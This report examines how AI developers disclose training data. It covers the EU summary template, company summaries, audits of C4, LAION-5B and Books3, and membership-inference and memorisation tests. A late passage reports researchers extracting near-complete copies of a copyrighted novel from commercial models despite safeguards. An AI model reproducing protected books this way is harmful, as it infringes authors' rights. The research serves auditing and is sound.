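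Meta gives her the best lead because it names public Instagram posts as a source. She can reasonably suspect that Meta used her drawing, but the company doesn't claim to train on every public post, and its datasets may exclude hers. It also doesn't say which of its models use images from Instagram.

xAI's European summary comes closest to describing the drawing itself. The company lists "visual art works" and social media images among the pictures it used for Grok 4.5, and says that its crawler began work in January 2024, when her website was still online. But the summary refers to "certain" works without identifying any. If she had posted the drawing on X, she could rely on xAI's promise not to train on posts by users who have opted out. She has no similar assurance for her website, because xAI says only that it respects "opt-out signals" and gives X as its example.

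None of the five companies gives her a yes or a no.

### The European template

The EU's AI Act requires companies to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they use to train general-purpose AI models, the EU's term for roughly what the US bills call foundation models. H.R. 7913, H.R. 8094 and the CLEAR Act use the same phrase, but the EU also requires companies to fill in a standard form. The European Commission published the form on 24 July 2025 in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, where it describes the form as a "common minimal baseline".

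The template is a six-page document in three parts, as Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, explain. The first part identifies the company and the model, and gives the amount of text, images, audio and video in broad ranges. The second covers the sources of the data:

- **Public datasets.** The company lists the large ones and describes the rest.
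- **Private datasets.** The company reports separately on licences from rightsholders and on data from other third parties.
- **Crawled data.** The company names its crawlers, gives the period of collection, and summarises the most relevant domain names.
- **User data.** The company reports whether it trained on people's use of the model or of its other products.
- **Synthetic data.** The company names the models that produced it, if they are on the market.
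- **Other sources.** Anything that doesn't fit elsewhere goes here.

The third part covers the removal of illegal content and what the company does when copyright owners opt out of text and data mining, which EU law otherwise generally permits.

The form doesn't require a list of individual works. According to a recital in the AI Act, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and should help people with legitimate interests enforce their rights. Those aims are in tension, because a copyright owner usually needs the technical detail to do that.

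The duty began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duty began. Shen and colleagues put the maximum fine for breaking the Act's transparency rules at 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, far more than California's $2,500.

### OpenAI under both laws

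OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before the model's European release. It is seven pages long and covers that model and later releases in its lifecycle. It contains several facts missing from the company's California statement.

The most useful disclosures concern synthetic data. In California, OpenAI says only that it uses some synthetic data. In Europe, it names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of that data, and adds that specialised internal models and third-party models produced more. A researcher who finds an odd behaviour in GPT-6 Astra therefore knows which earlier models it might have come from, although the third-party models are not named.

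OpenAI also names its crawler, GPTBot, so the illustrator could search her access logs for it. The company says GPTBot is designed to obey websites' instructions not to collect training data. OpenAI uses the US government's list of notorious piracy markets as "a signal" when it decides which websites to exclude, but that is not a promise to exclude them all.

Other answers are much less specific than the questions. Under large public datasets, OpenAI names only Common Crawl, and only as a source of text. It says it also used public collections of images but doesn't name them. For the most relevant domain names, it lists only kinds of website, such as research repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals".

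The question about commercial licences has yes and no boxes in xAI's summary. OpenAI ticked a third box in its version, "Other (see below)". It explains that its partnerships "may include" the right to display a partner's content, or access to archives that aren't public. A newspaper's readers therefore can't tell whether a deal with OpenAI put the paper's archive into the training data or only its headlines into ChatGPT.

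OpenAI ticked "no" when asked whether people's interactions with the model helped to train it, which is unsurprising because the public couldn't use the model yet. It ticked "yes" for interactions with its other products, which it says include ChatGPT and Codex. Someone who read only the first answer might wrongly conclude that OpenAI doesn't train on conversations.

OpenAI told Californians that it began collecting data in around 2018, but its European summary gives the period of crawling as around March 2013 to May 2026, which starts before OpenAI existed. The earlier date may refer to archives that other organisations collected and OpenAI obtained later, though the template has a separate section for public datasets. The illustrator therefore could not safely use the Californian date to rule out that the training data included a drawing she had taken offline in 2016.

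The template's size ranges also reveal little about the largest models. The top range for text starts at 10 trillion tokens, so a company would tick the same box for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens as for one trained on 150 trillion. OpenAI and xAI both ticked the top box for text, images, audio and video.

Their written answers are also very similar. Both companies describe their data as multilingual, with "strong English coverage and substantial representation across EU official languages", and list the kinds of website they crawled in the same order, from research repositories to region-specific portals. One may have copied the other, or both may have worked from the same draft. The wording is very unlikely to have come from a close study of two different datasets.

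The European summary is still clearly better than the Californian statement. The standard form probably accounts for much of the improvement, because most of the extra facts answer specific questions that aren't in AB 2013. But OpenAI also faced much larger fines in Europe, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the form from that of the fines.

### How well companies have complied

Before either law applied, the best measure of disclosure was the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard for major developers. Its data indicators include size, composition, processing, and whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that developers' average transparency scores in the 2024 edition were 34% for training data, 31% for how they reduce risks, and 15% for their models' effects on society. The scores were based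 on developers' own reports, so they measure what companies would voluntarily reveal in response to researchers' questions.

The European duty had little visible effect at first. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reported that GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's latest models still had no meaningful summaries. Blankvoort and colleagues searched exhaustively in January 2026 and found five summaries, none from a major developer.

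OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before the AI Office could begin enforcement. By 7 August the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the paper's three authors work, had found 39 summaries. The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80. New models and further searching explain some of the increase, and a quarter of the summaries come from Microsoft, but the timing suggests that the prospect of fines mattered. In California, OpenAI and Anthropic posted statements promptly under a law with much weaker penalties, perhaps because such short statements required so little work.

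The lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness, using 242 measures, 46 of them on crawled data alone. Transparency covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and usefulness covers whether people can find and understand it. But assessors who have only public documents can't check correctness against a company's actual data, so a company could earn a good grade with a detailed but false account.

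Of the 64 summaries graded so far, 27 received a D+ or worse for usefulness, including every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Google and xAI received Cs. The grades reflect the lab's own view of what the AI Act requires, and a company could reply that the Act asks for broad scope without technical detail. That is a reasonable defence for describing a dataset briefly, but a poor one for leaving out domain names when the form has a space for them.

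AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that by August, no company had identified the specific websites it crawled. Most of the companies that named Common Crawl didn't say which version they had used. Each version contains different pages, so a blogger who knew which one a company had used could look up whether her site was in it. Mistral didn't name its crawler, which makes it harder for website owners to block it.

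The summaries were hard to find. The lab discovered some of them almost by accident, on pages far from the rest of a model's documentation, although the Act's guidance calls for companies to publish them alongside the model. This matters because an illustrator is unlikely to search as hard as a team of researchers.

The lab also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but for which it couldn't find one. They include GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and 14 of Google's models. Whether some of these models need their own summaries may depend on whether one summary can cover several models. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, and might not need another for Sol if Sol is a modest variation on the same model. The lab thinks such powerful models should have their own summaries. Google's summaries cover whole families of models, which the lab considers too broad because Google can train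 models in the same family differently. Anthropic and Mistral file separate summaries for models in the same family, and the lab found important differences between them. The lab, citing Euractiv, says the AI Office is investigating compliance.

The best summaries show that the template has room for much more detail. Seven received an A+ for usefulness. Two of those were for the Swiss Apertus models, whose developers already publish a great deal about their data, but two others came from Bria AI, a company that makes image generators. These developers may have fewer secrets to protect or fewer lawsuits to fear than OpenAI, so their example doesn't prove that OpenAI could easily match them. But their summaries make it hard to blame the template for the missing domain names.

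## What researchers find when a whole dataset is open

Outsiders can't check the published summaries against the data behind GPT-6 Astra or Grok 4.5. But they can read some other datasets in full, and several groups have compared the contents of those datasets with what a short description would have revealed. The best-known audits date from 2021 to 2023 and cover datasets that are now old, so their figures are historical. Newer studies of open datasets have found many of the same problems.

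### The largest website in C4

Google researchers built C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, from English pages in Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot, and trained models such as T5 on it. A company could have accurately disclosed it as "filtered English web pages from Common Crawl". In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues counted how much of the text in C4's 365 million documents came from each website.

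The largest source of text in C4 was Google's patent search site, and another patent site was in the top ten. Google's site translates foreign patents into English by machine, and more than a tenth of the patents in C4 came from patent offices that require a language other than English, though some of those may have had human translations. Older patents had been scanned from paper, and the software that converted the scans to text misread some words. C4's "English web pages" therefore included machine-made text years before chatbots were common. A list of domains with token counts would have revealed the patents, but only a reader who knew how Google's site worked would have suspected the translations.

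C4 also contained answers to tests. For five tests of text generation, between 2% and 25% of the reference answers appeared in it word for word, ignoring capitals and punctuation. A model trained on C4 could score well on those items by recalling the answers. Researchers described this problem, called benchmark contamination, to the appeals court in xAI's case. A list of the dataset's domains would rarely reveal it, because test designers often take their material from ordinary news sites and encyclopedias.

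The most striking results concern text that isn't in C4. One filter dropped any page containing a word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine's autocomplete clean. Dodge and colleagues compared the corpus with a version made without this filter. By their figures, the filter removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the tokens, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only 31% belonged to groups that were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with medicine, law or politics.

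The filter removed 42% of the pages that a classifier labelled as African American English and 32% of those it labelled as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The classifier was trained on tweets, so its labels for web pages are rough. The filter worsened an existing shortage of African American English, which made up 0.07% of the final corpus, implying only about 0.11% before filtering.

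### Five billion links and 197,000 books

LAION-5B, a dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, was a public list of more than five billion links to images, with captions. None of the federal bills would clearly require that much detail. But outsiders didn't learn from the list alone that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse.

In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, a report for the Stanford Internet Observatory, Thiel (2023) describes searching the LAION-5B dataset for child sexual abuse images by hashing, a kind of fingerprinting that can match files with abuse images investigators already know about. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the team found more than 1,000 after checking only a subset of the files. Hashing also misses images that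 nobody has reported yet, so the true number is probably higher.

Even so, 1,000 images would be one in five million of the dataset's images. An auditor who checked 100,000 random images would have had about a 2% chance of seeing one of them. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports that the images came from a wide range of sources, so a domain list wouldn't have helped much either. LAION, the nonprofit that made the dataset, had less excuse for missing them. 404 Media found public chats in which its leaders acknowledged that their datasets might contain such material.

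LAION withdrew the dataset and, in August 2024, released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links to suspected abuse material. The cleanup didn't change the models that developers had already trained. As Fortune (2023) reported, the Stanford team had also asked people who built other datasets from LAION-5B to delete or clean them, and asked platforms to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion. Someone auditing a list of links also may not see what the developer downloaded, because websites can replace or delete images.

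The source label was more revealing for Books3, a collection of e-books that several developers used to train language models. TensorFlow's catalogue page, *the_pile_books3*, describes it as "all of bibliotik in plain .txt form" and gives no known licence. Bibliotik was a private site for sharing pirated e-books, so anyone who recognised the name could guess that publishers hadn't agreed to the books' inclusion. A summary that said only "books" would have concealed their source. Neither label shows whether a particular novelist's book is in the collection.

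In *Revealed*, an article in The Atlantic, Reisner (2023) analysed a copy of Books3, which Meta had used. The books were large blocks of unlabelled text, so Reisner searched them for ISBNs, the numbers that identify published editions, and looked those up in a book database. According to a later article excerpted in beSpacific's *These 183,000 Books Are Fueling the Biggest Fight in Publishing and Tech*, this identified 191,000 titles, of which 183,000 went into a public search tool. The catalogue page gives the total as 196,639 books. The tool therefore leaves out more than 13,000, and an author who finds nothing there can't be sure her work isn't in Books3. Finding a title doesn't prove infringement either, because some of the books were out of copyright, according to Creative Commons' *Towards a Books Data Commons for AI Training* (2024).

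In July 2026, Teknisk Ukeblad's *Norske bøker brukt til å trene KI* reported that a team from BI Norwegian Business School and Oslo Metropolitan University had mapped the Scandinavian books in Books3. The team found works by 27 Norwegian authors, including 21 of the 47 titles in a popular series by Margit Sandemo. An executive at the company that manages the series hadn't known the books were there, although The Atlantic had put most of the dataset's titles online almost three years earlier. Copyright owners could likewise miss notices in a public database, such as the one proposed in the CLEAR Act, unless somebody alerts them.

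### Missing and mistaken licences

Companies often disclose that some of their data is licensed, but these disclosures are only as reliable as the licence records, which are poor for public datasets. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) audited 1,858 datasets for fine-tuning, which is part of post-training. They manually searched papers, code repositories and the creators' own pages for the licence each dataset's creators had chosen, then compared it with the licence shown on three websites where developers find data. GitHub showed no licence for 72% of the datasets, Papers with Code for 70% and Hugging Face for 69%. After this search, about 30% still had none.

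The audit also reports that the websites made licences look too permissive in 29% of cases on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code. But these figures count a blank entry as too permissive if the dataset's creators had restricted its use. Without the blanks, the rates fall to about 9% on GitHub, 16% on Hugging Face and 2% on Papers with Code. The most serious errors concern the 432 datasets whose creators allowed only non-commercial or academic use. Hugging Face labelled 122 of those as open to commercial use, GitHub 58 and Papers with Code seven. Often the person who uploaded the dataset had mistakenly listed the licence for the creators' code as the licence for their data.

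Even a correctly labelled licence may not cover the text in a dataset. Many dataset creators compile material that other people wrote, and a licence for the collection doesn't give anyone rights to the documents inside it. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Common Pile v0.1* that this applies to well-known web corpora, including Ai2's earlier Dolma. They also warn of "license laundering", in which someone republishes a copyrighted work under a licence they had no right to grant.

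Kandpal and colleagues set out to build a corpus of only public domain and openly licensed text, and their work gives an idea of how much effort it takes to establish licences reliably. They collected eight terabytes from 30 sources and left out some popular datasets whose licence labels they didn't trust. For YouTube transcripts, they picked more than 2,000 channels by hand. For web pages, they searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons notices. Because a notice may cover only one photograph on a page, they also reviewed the 1,000 largest domains themselves and kept only those where the licence applied to everything.

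The domain list was useful because it was short enough for people to check. The full text alone would not have been enough, since a pirated essay reads the same as a licensed one. The team concedes that some wrongly licensed material probably got through.

Listing the works in a library's dataset takes little extra effort because libraries already keep records of each book. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Zittrain, 2025) describes a collection of 1,075,899 volumes that Google scanned at Harvard Library. The project identified 983,004 of them as public domain and released their text with bibliographic details for every volume. Reconstructing such a list for Books3 or a web crawl would be far harder after somebody had stripped out the titles.

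### Why a source label misleads

Filtering and mixing can make training data very different from the data collected. Kandpal and colleagues collected the Common Pile, then trained on a filtered and reweighted version called the "Comma dataset". To choose the weights, they trained a small model on each of the larger sources and favoured the sources whose models did well. They repeated some sources as many as 16 times in a run of two trillion tokens. A list of the 30 sources, even with their sizes, would not show how often each was repeated.

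The change can be just as large when a developer publishes everything. The pool of text that Ettinger and colleagues gathered for Olmo 3 had about nine times as much text from mathematical web pages as from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. The mix they trained on had about sixty times as much, because they repeated the maths and dropped a third of the encyclopedia text. Someone who audited only the pool would get the balance of the training data badly wrong. The published mix is a reconstruction of what the training runs sampled.

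A label can also mislead because the same work may appear in many places. Open Source Initiative's *A new paradigm for publishing library collections* reports that the Harvard project found about 41,000 likely duplicates in a single library's collection, roughly 4% of the volumes. Copies are far more common on the web, as the Olmo 3 team found when it removed duplicates. If a developer deletes Books3, the corpus could still contain a thriller by Jo Nesbø, another Norwegian author in that dataset, through a pirated copy on a website.

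Quotations are harder to trace than copies. Kandpal and colleagues note that US government publications, which are in the public domain, sometimes quote books that are still in copyright. A disclosure could accurately label this source "government documents", or even list every report by title. Neither would identify the quoted books, so finding them requires searching the text.

### What each kind of disclosure would have exposed

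The table relates these findings to the four levels of disclosure. Category summaries and domain lists are assumed to include the amount of text and to describe the data after filtering.

| Finding | Broad categories | Sources or domains | List of works | Access to the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patent site was the largest in C4 | Only with a category for patents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C4 included machine-translated patents | No | A hint at most | Partly, from each patent's country | Yes |
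| C4 contained test answers | No | Rarely | Rarely | Yes |
| C4's word filter removed far more African American English | No | No | No | Only with the pages from before the filter |
| LAION-5B linked to child abuse images | No | No | Not from the links alone | Yes, by matching the images |
| Books3 came from a pirate site | No | Yes, for anyone who knew the name | Recent bestsellers would suggest it | Recent bestsellers would suggest it |
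| Books3 contained a particular novel | No | No | Yes | Yes, by searching for the text or ISBN |
| Websites showed the wrong licence for a dataset | No | Only after checking with its creators | Only after checking with its creators | Only after checking with its creators |
| A government report quoted a novel | No | No | No | Yes, with a text search |
| Olmo 3 trained heavily on maths pages | Yes | Yes | Only if it counts repeats | Yes, from the mix but not the pool |

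Ten percentages describe the balance of Olmo 3's data better than billions of titles would, so a longer list isn't always more informative. Even the full dataset isn't enough to assess the word filter or the licences, but a company could supply what is missing with little effort. One sentence linking to C4's list of banned words would have let outsiders test the filter on any pages they liked, without access to the corpus. Dropping the explicit mention of filtering from H.R. 8094 removed an easy way to get such details.

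### From the data to the model

All these audits describe data. Researchers need a separate test to learn how the data affected a model, and Dodge and colleagues ran one for ethnic bias. They put 294,000 questions to UnifiedQA, a model built on T5. Each question named people of two ethnicities and asked, for example, which of them was a bad driver. The model tended to favour Jewish people and disfavour Arabs. The researchers then counted emotionally loaded words in C4 paragraphs that mentioned either group. They found that 73.2% of these words were positive in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish", compared with 65.7% in paragraphs mentioning "Arab".

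The text and the model show the same bias, so C4 is a plausible cause. But UnifiedQA was also trained on question-and-answer data, which could have introduced or strengthened the bias. Dodge and colleagues state that they had not shown a causal link. Showing one would require changing the text, retraining the model and comparing the answers.

The same gap affects authors. In *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) tested a range of models on 200 books from Books3. The amount memorised varied enormously by book and by model, and in extreme cases a model had memorised an entire book. A novelist who finds her title in Books3 therefore knows that developers who trained on the whole dataset used her work, but not whether any of their models can reproduce a page of it.

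Open data makes further tests possible. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* describes how Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty sampled about 5.68 million documents from Olmo 3's training data and estimated how much each one had influenced the model's answers. Literature seemed especially important for questions about people's feelings and intentions. To check, they made the model "unlearn" the most influential literary documents, and its score on those questions fell further than when it unlearned random ones. The random comparison matters because unlearning almost anything can damage a model. Even so, unlearning only approximates training without the documents from the start.

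Retraining a model is the more direct test, and it is becoming practical for small models. On 30 November 2026 Ai2 released Olmicro, a set of five models, with their training data, code and 1,707 checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, pretraining the smallest model, which has 275 million parameters, takes about a day on one machine with eight GPUs. A university group could retrain it without a particular source, or with data that a filter had removed, and see what changed. The largest K2-Horizon model has more than a thousand times as many parameters, so it might respond differently to the same change in data.

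## Testing from outside whether a work was in the training data

A novelist who wants to check what OpenAI has disclosed about GPT-6 Astra, or find out what it left out, has only the finished model to work with. Membership inference uses a model's response to a text to judge whether that text was in its training data. It works poorly for a single document in a large language model. If a model recites long stretches of a book, that is much better evidence, but most models recite very little of most books.

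### How membership inference works

Training lowers a model's loss on its training text. A tester can run a chapter through the model, record the probability it assigns to each token, and calculate the loss. The simplest test, described in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), classifies any text with a loss below a set threshold as training data.

Unfortunately, loss mostly measures how predictable a text is. A standard software licence will have a low loss in almost any model, while an experimental poem may have a high loss even in a model that trained on it. Better tests use a reference model, which is as similar as possible to the target model but did not train on the text. With one reference model, the score for a text x of n tokens is

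s(x) = (1/n) [log p_target(x) − log p_reference(x)]

The score is high when the target assigns the text a much higher probability than the reference does. The tester flags the text if its score is above the threshold.

The true positive rate is the share of works in the training data that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other works that it flags. Lowering the score threshold for flagging a work raises both. To compare tests without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUC, the chance that a random work from the training data scores higher than a random work from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

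A test with a low false positive rate can still produce mostly false accusations. Suppose authors test 10,000 works, of which the developer used 100. The test catches 10% of the works the developer used and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That makes 10 correct flags and 99 false ones, so the developer used only about 9% of the flagged works. The test also misses the other 90 works the developer used.

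If the developer had used 5,000 of the works, the same test would produce 500 correct flags and 50 false ones. How likely a flag is to be correct therefore depends on how many of the works the developer used, which is roughly what the authors were trying to find out.

### How well the tests work on language models

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested whether such attacks could identify the training documents of models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The models had been trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. In most settings, the tests barely beat guessing. One reason was that developers train on enormous datasets and go through them only a few times, so each document leaves little trace. The other was that documents outside the dataset may share a good deal of text with documents inside it, which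 makes the two hard to tell apart. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argued that the tests do work on language models, but only when the tester examines many documents together.

These studies left open whether better tests would succeed. The best tests need many reference models, which are expensive to train. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 of them, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. They trained each on a random half of a pool of web documents, so they could compare the loss on a document between models that had trained on it and models that hadn't. For models trained in the usual way, with one pass through the data, the test's AUC never reached 0.7. It rose to almost 0.8 with ten passes.

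For one model, Hayes and colleagues looked at the 1,000 documents that the test flagged most confidently. Of these, 713 were in the training data, and random choice would have found about 500. A test that is wrong about 29% of the time even on its most confident results would be weak evidence in court. However, a test can detect documents that the model will practically never reproduce. Even the easiest of the 713 to reproduce would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

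Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran an unusually well-controlled experiment on OLMo 2, an earlier Ai2 model. Ai2 has published the model's training data and the order in which it was used. The team repeated a late, 50-billion-token stage of training on the 1-billion-parameter version. They matched documents into 7,814 pairs by source, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. Ai2's own model had trained on the same data without the insertions, so it was an almost ideal reference, better than any an outsider would have when testing a commercial model.

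With a single threshold for all kinds of text and a false positive rate of 1%, the standard test still detected only 3.8% of new documents that the model had trained on once. In the example of the 10,000 works, that would mean about four correct flags and 99 false ones. An improved version detected 8.8%. Without a reference model, the tests did little better than guessing.

A work is much easier to detect when it is repeated in the training data. At the same false positive rate, the share of scientific papers the test detected rose from 6% after one exposure to 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight. These figures are rough because each level of repetition had only about 100 pairs. They suggest that a bestseller with many copies on the web is easier to detect than an obscure novel.

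Documents that the team inserted early had lost at least 79% of their measured peak effect by the end of the stage. Post-training, however, left 89% of the average effect in place, so turning a model into a chatbot would not necessarily hide what it had trained on.

Testing a collection was far more successful than testing one document. With the near-ideal reference, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the inserted documents. With the checkpoint Ai2 had published from before this stage, which an outsider could obtain, 87 pairs were needed for the same chance. A newspaper with thousands of articles is therefore better able to detect training on its work than a novelist with one book.

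The newspaper would still need similar articles that the developer had definitely not used. In the experiment, inserting scientific papers lowered the model's loss by 0.042 per token on other scientific papers that it had never trained on. That was larger than the extra drop of 0.023 that came from inserting a particular paper. Without a good comparison group, a newspaper could easily mistake training on other newspapers' articles for training on its own.

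Larger models may not be much easier to test. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tried 18 tests on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, matching the documents inside and outside the training data by features such as date and vocabulary. The best average AUC was 0.68. Scores improved up to 13 billion parameters and then levelled off. When the team deliberately mismatched the two groups, some AUCs moved by as much as 0.42, so a careless comparison can make a test look much better or worse than it is.

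Most of these tests also need the probability the model assigns to each token in a text the tester supplies. Anyone can calculate these probabilities for an open-weight model, whose weights are available to download. Commercial services often don't provide the probabilities, so a novelist may be unable to run the test.

### Why a flag does not prove use

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) makes a more basic objection. To persuade a judge, an author has to show that the test would be unlikely to flag her book if the developer had not used it. That requires knowing how the same model would have behaved without the book. She can't retrain a commercial model to find out, because she has neither the rest of the data nor the money. She therefore can't establish the false positive rate, even with a better test.

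Zhang and colleagues reject the other ways researchers have tried to estimate the rate. Some researchers run the test on articles published after the model's training ended, but these articles mention new events, which alone may make them harder for the model to predict. Others compare articles from just before and just after the cutoff. This is fairer, but it doesn't measure the rate for older works, and the developer may have collected the website a year before the official cutoff.

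A third approach compares a published work with drafts that the author never released. Zhang and colleagues object with an imaginary case in which J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. Even if a developer removed every excerpt of the books from its training data, the model would still assign a higher probability to the version with "Harry Potter", because it would have trained on encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan sites about him. Comparing the book with unreleased drafts can't correct for this effect of publication on the rest of the web.

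For the same reason, the chatbot summaries of books that some authors offered as evidence when they sued OpenAI prove little.

This standard is arguably too strict, since courts often rely on evidence with an uncertain error rate. The experiment on OLMo 2 also shows that researchers can measure the error rate if they control the training. But they could do so because Ai2 had published almost everything about the model, and when the training data is public, an author can search it instead of using the test. The test is least reliable when developers keep their data secret, which is when authors would need it most.

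Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, similarly consider current tests insufficient on their own as evidence in copyright disputes. They found that the tests become less reliable if a developer rewords the text before training. They point out that the court in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the lawsuit by book authors that led to the $1.5 billion settlement, relied on documents and the company's admissions and did not consider any technical analysis of the model.

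### Markers planted in advance

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence. One is a random marker, often called a canary, that the owner adds before publishing. A news site could give each article a random nine-digit number. Later, a tester compares the probability the model assigns to the real number with the probabilities it assigns to the alternatives. If the site chose the number at random from N possibilities and the model had no contact with it, the chance that the real number ranks among the top k is at most

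k / N

There are a billion nine-digit numbers, so the chance of the real number landing in the top ten by coincidence is at most one in 100 million. The tester can work this out without a reference model or any knowledge of the other training data. The calculation assumes that nobody repeats the number elsewhere. A meaningless string hidden in a page's code is less likely to be repeated than an invented fact, which readers might discuss.

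A watermark spreads a similar signal through the text itself. Software uses a secret random key to favour some words over others, and a model that trains on enough of this text picks up the same slight preference. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected a watermark in only 5% of the training text. Watermarking suits companies that publish machine-written text better than novelists who don't want software choosing their words.

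Markers can't help with works that developers have already collected. A marker that appears once may affect the model too little to be detected, but if the owner repeats it on every page, the developer's deduplication may remove it. A program that extracts the visible text from a web page may also discard markers placed in hidden code. Detecting a marker shows that the model trained on a copy of the page, but not necessarily one that the developer took from the owner's site.

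*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) describes markers that steer a model towards particular topics, so the signal does not depend on exact wording. Detection with these markers reached an AUC above 0.86 even after someone had paraphrased the whole document. But other writers might repeat a marker that has a meaning, which weakens the simple calculation of the odds of a coincidental match that makes random numbers persuasive.

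### Measuring what a model can recite

The third kind of evidence is a long passage that the model reproduces word for word. Researchers measure how readily it does so by giving the model the start of a passage and calculating the probability that it continues with the exact words of the original. This is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as a passage gets longer. A model that gave each of 50 tokens a 90% probability would reproduce the whole passage only about once in 200 attempts. Ordinary prose is much less predictable than that, so even a one-in-a-thousand probability of reproducing a passage is very high if the model has not memorised it.

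Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used that figure as their threshold. They tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3. They moved through each book about ten characters at a time, prompting the model with 50 tokens and using the next 50 as the target. The result for each book is the share of its text that falls within at least one passage above the threshold.

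To check that the method did not count lucky guesses, the researchers tried it on novels published after the models' training ended. In one of these novels, no passage except the copyright notice and popular quotations had even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of appearing in a model's output.

Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books, but some had memorised much of particular books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* by this measure, and the team used the book's first few words to get it to generate a nearly exact copy. The same model had memorised only about 0.6% of the passages in a random sample from Books3, so a low average doesn't rule out extensive memorisation of individual books.

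The next table uses a stricter threshold of one in a hundred. All three models were trained on Books3, which includes both books. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, the first plaintiff named in *Kadrey v. Meta*.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Memorisation also varied between similarly sized models from different companies. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B. Copies elsewhere on the web probably explain some of the difference between famous and obscure books. The differences between models also depend on how developers trained them, such as how thoroughly they removed duplicates from the training data.

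Commercial models can reproduce books too, despite safeguards meant to prevent it. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, obtained these shares of the same Harry Potter book, nearly word for word, from four models that companies offered in 2025:

| Model | Share of the book |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
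| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The experiments differed from model to model, so the table is not a ranking. Harry Potter is also an extreme case. Ahmed and colleagues tested eleven books still in copyright, and most experiments reproduced 10% of the text or less.

### What reciting a book does and does not show

A model that reproduces several distinctive pages of a work almost certainly trained on them. Such a long match could not happen by chance, and if the model has no access to web search, the text could only have come from its weights. This is much more persuasive evidence than a slightly low loss, and a judge can understand it without knowing any statistics.

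It is less clear where the developer got the text. A recited chapter could come from a licensed e-book, a pirated one, or a fan site that had copied the chapter. Short passages are even weaker evidence of the source. Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not been trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It could reproduce passages in four places, but these contained famous quotations, including one from the King James Bible and one from a speech by Barack Obama. Someone who saw only the matches might have concluded that Microsoft had used the book.

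Novels have the same problem. The seven largest models in the study had all memorised the same few passages from Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and people quote those passages widely online. An author who wants to show that a developer used her book should test passages that nobody quotes, though a model is least likely to have memorised those.

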